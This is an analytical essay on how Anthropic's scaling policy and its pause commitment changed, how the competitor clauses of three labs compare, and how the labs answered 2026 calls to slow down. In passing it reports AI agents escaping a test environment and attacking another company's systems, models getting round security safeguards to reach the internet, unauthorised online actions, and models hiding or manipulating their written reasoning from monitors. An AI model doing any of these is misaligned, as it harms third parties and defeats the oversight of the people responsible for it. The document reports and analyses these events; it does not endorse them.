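Anthropic (2023) modelled the policy loosely on the US government's rules for handling dangerous germs, which require stricter precautions for deadlier ones. It sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A chess program was ASL-1. Claude 2, one of the leading models of the time, was ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but didn't yet seem to add much risk. A model would count as ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help.

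The levels worked as if-then rules. If a model reached ASL-3, Anthropic had to guard it well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal it. Anthropic could release the model only if experts who tried hard to misuse it found no risk of catastrophe. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling" of its models, delay releasing them, or both.

Anthropic couldn't yet describe safeguards for models several generations away, so it promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. It thought the ASL-3 rules might start to matter "in the next year or two". That forecast was about right, since it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards 20 months later, in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) writes that having to meet the standard pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In this case, expecting more dangerous models led a lab to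 prepare for them.

Anthropic also wrote in a footnote to the 2023 policy that it might relax its precautions if the world's defences improved, but not on the grounds that other companies' models were already dangerous. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

### How the escape clause grew

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy group GovAI, quote its example of a "clearly bad actor" building AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped. Anthropic could then loosen its own restrictions if AI would help with the defence.

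The second version, in October 2024, had a much wider exception. The first version's exception had applied only if a rival was on the verge of destroying the world. Now Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. This could easily happen in ordinary competition. Anthropic would also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate the danger.

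Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) put the exception in a footnote. The main text still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund say many people took the pause commitment as binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

On May 14, 2025, the same month it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic also removed sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 security had to cover. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users tricking a model into helping with weapons, and that very few employees would be able to steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it.

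### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. It separated the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It also removed the language implying that Anthropic would pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The sentence with that concession was still in the policy in July.

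The change matters most for AI that can greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required such a model to have, at a minimum, security that could stop a foreign government from stealing it. Anthropic now recommends that level of security to the industry. Its own plan is to do ambitious research on security, keep and analyse records of all its critical AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically, and get better at finding ways around its own safeguards. It still promises to keep the ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, regardless of what its competitors do.

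Version 3.0 also introduced risk reports, which Anthropic has to publish every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is a public list of safety goals. Anthropic grades itself on these goals but doesn't have to meet them.

### What Anthropic still promises about its rivals

An appendix to the policy contains three promises that depend on competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI's contribution to research is plausibly a substantial reason the pace of progress has doubled, or soon will, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

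Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make AI training nine times as effective each year, a lab would have to make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough to achieve that.

These are the three promises in version 3.4, the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026):

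- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
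- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

In terms of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic promises to be careful if it is far ahead or if everyone else is careful too. None of these promises requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to race is greatest.

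The promises also require strong evidence. Suppose three rivals are close to building a highly capable model, and Anthropic gives each an 80% chance of having strong precautions. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three do is 0.8³, or about 51%. That isn't strong evidence, so the second promise would not apply, even though each rival is probably careful.

Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below the next threshold, it had to treat the model as if it had crossed it. By contrast, the appendix doesn't require Anthropic to delay if it can't tell how advanced or careful its rivals are. Labs hide their best models from each other for months, so Anthropic often won't be able to tell.

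Although Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it remains free to do so and says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. It added a clarification to this effect in April, after readers found the original wording unclear. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that on November 30 the company still delayed a new model by six weeks to improve safeguards against unauthorised hacking. But without the commitment, Anthropic has much more freedom to decide when a delay is necessary.

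### Was the change justified?

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but became more positive after studying it. Their main worry is that the company is now more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. Anthropic will not face the same reaction if it admits to unacceptable danger in a risk report and then justifies going ahead. An actual pause would also have shown governments and other companies that Anthropic took the danger seriously enough to make a sacrifice.

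Williams and Freund also report that some people have lost trust in Anthropic's commitments. Anyone who thought the pause commitment was binding has reason to wonder whether Anthropic will keep the new ones when that becomes difficult. Williams and Freund were less troubled, because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and knew about the escape clause.

In their view, Anthropic had three options if its safeguards weren't ready in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last option because they think being honest is better than keeping a promise on paper that the company would not follow.

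Anthropic has also argued that its old rules discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a threshold. A company that has to pause when its tests show danger has a reason to interpret the results generously, and the results were often ambiguous enough to allow this. Anthropic says its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. It then supported a long laboratory trial, but those results were ambiguous too. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

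This is a good argument for not letting people who would lose money if a model had crossed a threshold decide whether it has, but a weaker one for removing the penalty. Drivers have a reason to lie about how much they have drunk, so police use breath tests, and drunk driving remains illegal. In 2026 nobody had an equally reliable test for AI, but Anthropic could have let outside evaluators make the decision.

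Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a blog post that Williams and Freund summarise. He acknowledged that moving away from implied promises to pause was the biggest change. He stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken, argued that the highest security standards were not yet possible, and thought sufficient regulation did not look likely. Williams and Freund reply that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for it.

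Karnofsky's claim about the highest standard is well supported. RAND, a research institute, has defined five levels of security for AI models, and it says the fifth, which is meant to stop the most capable governments, is "currently not possible". But the minimum in Anthropic's old policy corresponded to RAND's less demanding fourth level, so the impossibility of level five doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped that commitment. In May 2025 Anthropic had called the safeguards in its policy "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later it wrote that the strongest ones "might prove outright impossible" without collective action. It may have learned in the meantime how hard they were.

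The harshest criticism came in November 2026 from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for human control of AI. In *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, says Anthropic's pursuit of self-improving AI shows that the company's safety commitments are "not worth the blogs they are posted on". The institute accuses Anthropic of abandoning its promises to pause and removing key tripwires for self-improvement.

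Much of this is fair. Version 3.0 did drop the pause. It also removed a threshold: once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a full case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. However, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and has met some of the goals that replaced its old commitments. One was to build an internal method of finding ways around its filters for biological and chemical weapons, and for that method to work at least as well as a public programme that offered rewards to hundreds of people. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a completion date of October 6, 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose this goal and judged the result itself, and a company can meet every such goal without having to slow down.

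### Did an expected rival cause the change?

In the policy, the reason Anthropic emphasised was careless competitors. In the announcement it published the same day, it instead blamed ambiguous tests, political hostility to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the highest standards alone. The last reason is closest to the argument about rivals, but a safeguard can be too hard for one company even if nobody is competing with it.

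Anthropic's own progress was also making the old policy harder to keep. On February 10, two weeks before version 3.0, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for doing a junior researcher's work, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic may have removed the threshold because it expected to reach the next one, which would have required much more expensive protection against theft by governments. Avoiding paperwork was probably not the motive, since Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

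Anthropic's decision still depended on its expectation of more powerful AI. It wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels. If it had expected to reach them in the 2050s, the promise would not have constrained it in 2026, and it could have left the promise in place. So the same expectation that led Anthropic to make the promise in 2023 helped lead it to withdraw the promise once the demanding part seemed near. The timing also fits a simpler commercial explanation, that a company will readily make a promise but drop it when keeping it would hurt its business.

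### The threshold arrives

The question became practical within nine months. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It had just released Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had reached the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

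Counting expected progress makes sense for safety, because a lab that waits for proof could adopt safeguards too late. Anthropic warned in its October share prospectus that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and a week later added that this had already happened once. But outsiders can't check the decision, because Anthropic's forecasts for future models were among the material it had stopped METR from publishing.

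If Williams and Freund are right about the old incentives, Anthropic should now be more willing to admit that it has reached a threshold. It did admit this before it had to, but other pressures could also explain the announcement. A prospectus has to disclose important facts, and METR's finding that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold had been public for five days. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

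Reaching the threshold could also trigger the promises about competitors, because they cover models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". The company hasn't said which future models it has in mind or when it expects them. If those models are imminent, it has to decide whether it has a clear lead and whether its rivals' precautions are strong. In the filing, it said it was still "evaluating the implications".

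### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

The other two leading labs also have competitor clauses. OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It lets OpenAI lower its requirements for a type of dangerous capability if another developer builds or releases a model with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering the requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

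Google DeepMind's clause, in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, is much vaguer. The company says some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole field adopts them. Security is the clearest example, because guarding one model closely achieves little if thieves can steal an equally powerful one elsewhere. Google DeepMind therefore treats these safeguards as recommendations to the industry and says its own adoption may depend on what others do.

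| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Stricter promises apply if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong precautions | A rival has built or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Other developers don't adopt similar protections |
| What the lab may relax | The industry-wide recommendations, which bind Anthropic only if a trigger applies | Safeguards for that danger, which must stay stricter than the rival's | Safeguards that work well only if the whole field adopts them |
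| Who decides | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if comparison with rivals is a major reason to proceed | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee | Internal governance bodies review safety plans, but the clause names no decision-maker |
| What the lab must disclose | If it relies on the comparison when industry-wide risk is high: how its models and safeguards compare with rivals', how this affected the decision, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to win regulation | The change, and evidence that its safeguards are still stricter | Nothing specific to the clause |

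OpenAI's clause has the strictest evidence requirement, because it applies only after a rival has acted. Under Anthropic's second version, a forecast that a rival was about to catch up would have been enough. Under its current policy, Anthropic doesn't need an exception, because the more demanding safeguards aren't binding.

Anthropic has the strongest rules about who must approve a decision that relies on comparison with competitors. But its board and trust have to approve the decision only if the comparison plays "a major role", and Anthropic decides whether it does.

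### If the safeguards are six months late

Suppose a lab's new model crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Adequate safeguards will take another six months, and a rival is three months behind.

Anthropic's 2023 policy requires the lab to wait even if it is three months behind a rival. An exception applies only if the rival is recklessly close to causing a global catastrophe. Under the 2024 version, the lab can lower its safeguards while urging the US government to act, if it can argue that the rival is about to pass the threshold and the rival lacks equivalent safeguards.

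The first promise in the current policy doesn't apply here, because the lab doesn't have a clear lead. If there is strong evidence that the rival and any other close competitors are careful, the lab has to delay until it is as careful as they are. If the rival is careless, or the lab can't tell, the lab doesn't have to delay, but it does have to carry on with its own safety plans and account for the risk in its next report.

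OpenAI's framework requires it to hold back the release, because the rival hasn't built its model yet. At the "critical" level, OpenAI would also have to stop work on its own model, because that level requires safeguards during development. After three months, if the rival has built its model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own within the limits its framework sets. Google DeepMind would normally hold back a wide release until an internal body had approved the case that the model was safe, but its clause on rivals is too vague to tell whether the rival would change that.

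The best argument for Anthropic's current approach is that a careful lab that stops completely for six months could fall behind a careless rival. If the rival reaches the threshold in the third month, it has the most powerful AI to itself for the next three. If that AI doubles the rate of progress, the rival makes six months' worth of ordinary progress in those three months, while the careful lab makes none. The careful lab then resumes work in second place, with less influence over what happens next.

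But if the lab went ahead immediately, somebody would definitely be using a dangerous model without adequate safeguards for all six months. If the lab waited, this would happen only in the last three months, and it might not happen at all if the rival was slower than expected or also chose to wait.

A lab that waits until the rival has caught up, as OpenAI's clause requires, would keep the first three months safe and could still respond, but it might learn only months later that it had been overtaken. A lab that acts on a forecast can instead give up its safeguards because of a rival that is actually a year behind.

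## The 2026 calls to slow down, and what the labs then did

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, partly because a lab that stopped alone might fall behind careless rivals. Seven months later, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, the chairman of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk said within nine hours that the industry should slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI have since delayed some training, but they have also released new models and handed more of their research to AI.

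### From June to November

Anthropic had said in early June that it wanted an option to slow or pause frontier AI so that society and alignment research could keep up (Quartz, 2026). Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

In July more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They warned that labs might be close to automating AI research, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of AI development, but they didn't ask any company to slow down. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The statement had 1,171 signatories by late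 July and 1,386 by September.

That same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked another company's systems. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this incident and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability as signs of growing risk. The company had paused one stage of training for two weeks. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Yicai, adds that the largest run planned for that stage stayed on hold after other work resumed. Altman said he still expected to release new models soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones.

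OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Three days later Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". One of his reasons was that OpenAI watches for bad intentions by reading the reasoning its models write out as they work, and this is becoming less reliable. Newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He thought the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other AI, but he did not accept this as an excuse for recklessness. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

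On Saturday, September 12, with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic still in the news, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the essay appeared at 10 a.m. in New York, Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, by then Google DeepMind's chairman, called the essay's direction correct but said the details needed work.

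President Trump pushed back on the calls to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But on September 29 he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on December 3 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, but a company could do all of this without delaying a model.

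Agreeing on an actual speed has been harder. In October Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find pacing difficult, and getting every frontier developer to agree on a method even harder. On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, which proposed legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken. Altman and Brockman published their own proposals the same day.

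### How pacing differs from a pause

In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Pacing, by contrast, means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

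Amodei wants governments to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He also wants a waiting period before a lab can use a new model to improve the next one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they also consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

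A rule based on capability levels can turn into a pause, because a lab whose model reaches a level has to wait until the safeguards are ready, even if that takes two years. Such a rule is close to the promise Anthropic dropped in February, except that a law would bind its rivals too. Amodei's position is therefore consistent with an assurance game, in which a lab is willing to be careful if the others are.

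He proposed three steps in September. Labs would admit embedded evaluators, then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. He thought the most feasible international agreement was a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expected a speed limit on self-improving AI to be the hardest to agree on, but argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would lose a country little strategic advantage. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side with a deterrent.

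Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models become critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger, if labs used it for alignment. But he also says democracies can't slow down by more than their lead over China without being overtaken by Chinese projects. According to the blogger Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. So unless China slows down too, or the lead grows, his plan can't provide most of the time he wants. This helps explain why he wants tighter chip export controls alongside a slowdown.

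### Why now and not in 2023

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so researchers should learn more from each extra month.

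This is a good argument about research that can't be done until dangerous models exist. But labs could have used extra time in 2023 to secure their computers against theft, and governments could have worked out how to check what companies were training. The July signatories complained that the world still lacked the tools to control the pace of AI. Those tools take years to build, and work on them could have started without a dangerous model.

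### How much time the waiting period buys

Anthropic has begun trying the waiting period itself. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work. Amodei proposes a law with an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

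The lab doesn't stand still during the wait, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research $g$ times as fast. In a wait of $w$ days, the lab does work that would have taken $w/g$ days with the new model, so it loses

$$w - \frac{w}{g} = w\left(1 - \frac{1}{g}\right)$$

days. If the new model makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait costs the lab 2.3 days and a 90-day wait costs it 15. If it makes research ten times as fast, the costs are 12.6 and 81 days. The delay is shorter still if the lab would have spent part of the time testing the new model anyway.

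In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic loses control. Six waits of 14 days would then buy 84 days. That estimate is generous because it leaves out any progress made during the waits. If each generation made research only 20% faster, the six waits would buy 14 days in all.

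The rule would matter more in the situation that worries Amodei most, in which each model builds a better one almost immediately. Making each generation wait 14 days before working on the next would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would allow only four. The 14-day version would do little to slow today's progress, but it could stop a lab from going through several generations in a week, provided the lab kept to it when the stakes were highest.

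### What the labs did

Public statements are cheap, so the table sets them beside what Anthropic and OpenAI did between August and early December 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Called for | Slower growth in capabilities, enforced by law | Voluntary slowdowns, shared safety standards and limits on superintelligence |
| Training delayed | Next model's pretraining moved from November to January at the earliest | Two-week pause in one stage of training, with the largest run on hold for longer; a further delay in September |
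| Release or use delayed | General release of new frontier models on hold; full internal use of one model postponed; 14-day wait | Astra's release slowed for extra safety tests |
| Resources for safety | Dozens of technical staff moved and over 100 more moving | Monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models |
| Evaluators admitted | METR staff, in its offices from October | Pilot with four organisations, announced November 16 |
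| Models released | Claude Mythos 5.2 shortly before November 10; Claude Fable 5.2 by November 18 | GPT-6 Astra on September 3; GPT-6.2 Astra by November 18 |
| Research done by AI | Told investors on November 10 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research | 3.1 workdays of agents for each human workday by mid-August |
| Asked of government | Compulsory testing, power to block training, tighter chip export controls | A federal framework of safety standards |

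Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, so postponing it is a real delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. The company also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. According to Parekh, Amodei considers six weeks a long time in a race where the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei intends to withhold new frontier models from general release until Anthropic has better filters against misuse.

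The staff moves are also substantial. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the people moving come mainly from the teams that build and run Anthropic's models, and include several senior leaders. Moving them slows capability work as well as helping safety. But the number of people moved doesn't show how much computing power they will get, and OpenAI's Superalignment team had plenty of talent but too few chips.

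OpenAI's record is harder to interpret because its delays overlapped with new work. On August 28, ten days after it announced its slowdown, it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. A lab can also hold back its largest run and still learn faster from many smaller ones. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August, at about the time of the training pause.

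With the release of Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, Google had released four models in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. All four came after Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's essay. The releases show that endorsing pacing in September required no visible change in Google's release schedule. They don't prove that Google ignored the call, because a lab finishes most of the work on a model before its release, and slower training in the autumn might not affect releases until 2027. Both points also apply to the new versions of GPT-6 and Claude.

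### Three explanations for the change

The labs may have changed course because AGI seemed closer, because they had seen direct evidence of danger, or because political and commercial pressure made restraint useful. These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | When labs should act | Who should call for a slowdown | What costs labs should accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI seems closer | When forecasts shorten, even without an accident | Researchers at many labs, especially those who see the newest systems | Delays to future models |
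| Direct evidence of danger | Soon after an incident or an alarming test | First the lab involved, then labs with similar systems | Whatever it takes to fix the fault |
| Outside pressure | Before elections, new laws or share sales | Executives more than staff | Visible but cheap steps, and rules that also bind rivals |

The early calls to slow down fit the explanation that AGI seemed closer. Anthropic asked for a way to slow AI development in June, before OpenAI's July incident. The employees' statement was about the automation of AI research and didn't mention any accident. Its signatories came from many companies, including some that had released no frontier model. But a short timeline isn't enough to explain the calls. In February 2025, Anthropic already thought its "country of geniuses" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and it didn't call for the industry to slow down. A year later, with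 the date closer, it dropped its commitment to pause.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind in September. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents had behaved like a fanatical group, attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His first reason supports two of the explanations, because faster progress makes AGI seem closer and is also something the labs had measured.

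Direct evidence best explains OpenAI's actions. It slowed training within weeks of the July incident, and again in September after another model got around its safeguards. Much of what it added was monitoring, the obvious remedy. 刘 reports that the new system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Other labs had reason to worry too. Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its own models in July, and in early August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions online during its tests.

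Anthropic's November delay fits this pattern less well. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. But he had written in September that every lab should act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it, so that incident may have led Anthropic to delay training four months later.

Outside pressure best explains the timing of the September endorsements. The midterm elections were less than eight weeks away, Coxon had just resigned, and members of Congress wanted to be seen acting on AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

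But about 84% of the employees who had signed by September did so before the end of July, before any of this had happened. Most of them had less to gain from pleasing Congress than their chief executives did, although they also risked little by signing a request to the government. Anthropic announced its largest steps on November 30, 27 days after the vote, which suggests that the labs weren't only trying to get through the elections. But the pressure hadn't ended. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing.

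### Did slowing down cost anything?

Anthropic's six-week delay is good evidence of its sincerity only if the delay hurt the company. Anthropic had raised $81 billion from its share offering on November 19, so it had ample money to cover the delay. Its shares then rose 7–8% on the morning of the announcement. If investors had expected the delay to damage the company, the price should have fallen.

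One day's trading can't show why the price rose. Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption. Amodei's statement that no incident had caused the delay may have reassured people who had heard them. Investors may also have decided that a careful company was less likely to suffer a disaster or provoke a ban. The shares had fallen below their offering price of $83 the week before, so some of the rise may have been a recovery.

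If investors like restraint, labs have a commercial reason to practise it, which is roughly what Amodei means by a race to the top. That also makes a lab's motive harder to establish, because a lab that cared only about its share price might have done the same.

OpenAI took a bigger commercial risk in August by delaying its largest training run. According to 刘, its revenue had grown by 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some shareholders were already disappointed that it was falling behind Anthropic, whose quarterly revenue had passed $11.5 billion, and the delay could only make catching up harder. Online sceptics suggested that labs might start to blame safety whenever a training run went badly. Outsiders could not tell from a blog post whether safety was the real reason for a delay, which is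 another reason to want evaluators who can see the training data.

### Sacks's dare and the charge of strategic retreat

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, responded to the September endorsements by challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it, according to Berkowitz. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements would turn out to be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an "election-season psyop".

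Altman accepted the premise. According to ABC News, he said he would welcome federal safety standards but that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law, or for an exemption from the antitrust rules that restrict agreements between competitors. Amodei had committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators but thought some forms of coordination would need government support. By the end of November both companies had voluntarily delayed training, which is more than Sacks seems to have expected.

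His test wouldn't settle whether a company is seeking regulatory capture. A company could pass by delaying one model and still lobby for rules that favour it. Sacks had spent the same day promoting the argument that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. If he is right, a sincere lab might refuse to slow down alone for that reason, and so fail the test.

A related charge is that the labs are giving up a little speed to avoid losing much more. In June, Santa Cruz Works' opinion piece *AI Brake Check* accused Anthropic of asking someone else to build a brake that it didn't intend to be the first to use. Anthropic has since slowed down slightly. Häggström's more serious objection is that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do, so Anthropic should adopt the longer wait now. He supports a proposal called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise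 Awareness" (SURA).

Amodei replies that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. He believes people can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that it isn't always clear when the company had a real choice.

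Amodei's proposed law is better evidence against the charge than his account of his motives. A company trying to head off tough regulation would probably want one weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits. Amodei instead wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and he says that obeying the law should not shield a company from liability for harm. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden small competitors. Testers could block public releases and also the training of models for internal use, which could stop Anthropic's most valuable research.

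These requests place no burden on Anthropic until Congress acts on them. As things stand, Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether it has made enough progress to resume. Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, so it can drop the 14-day wait as easily as it adopted it.
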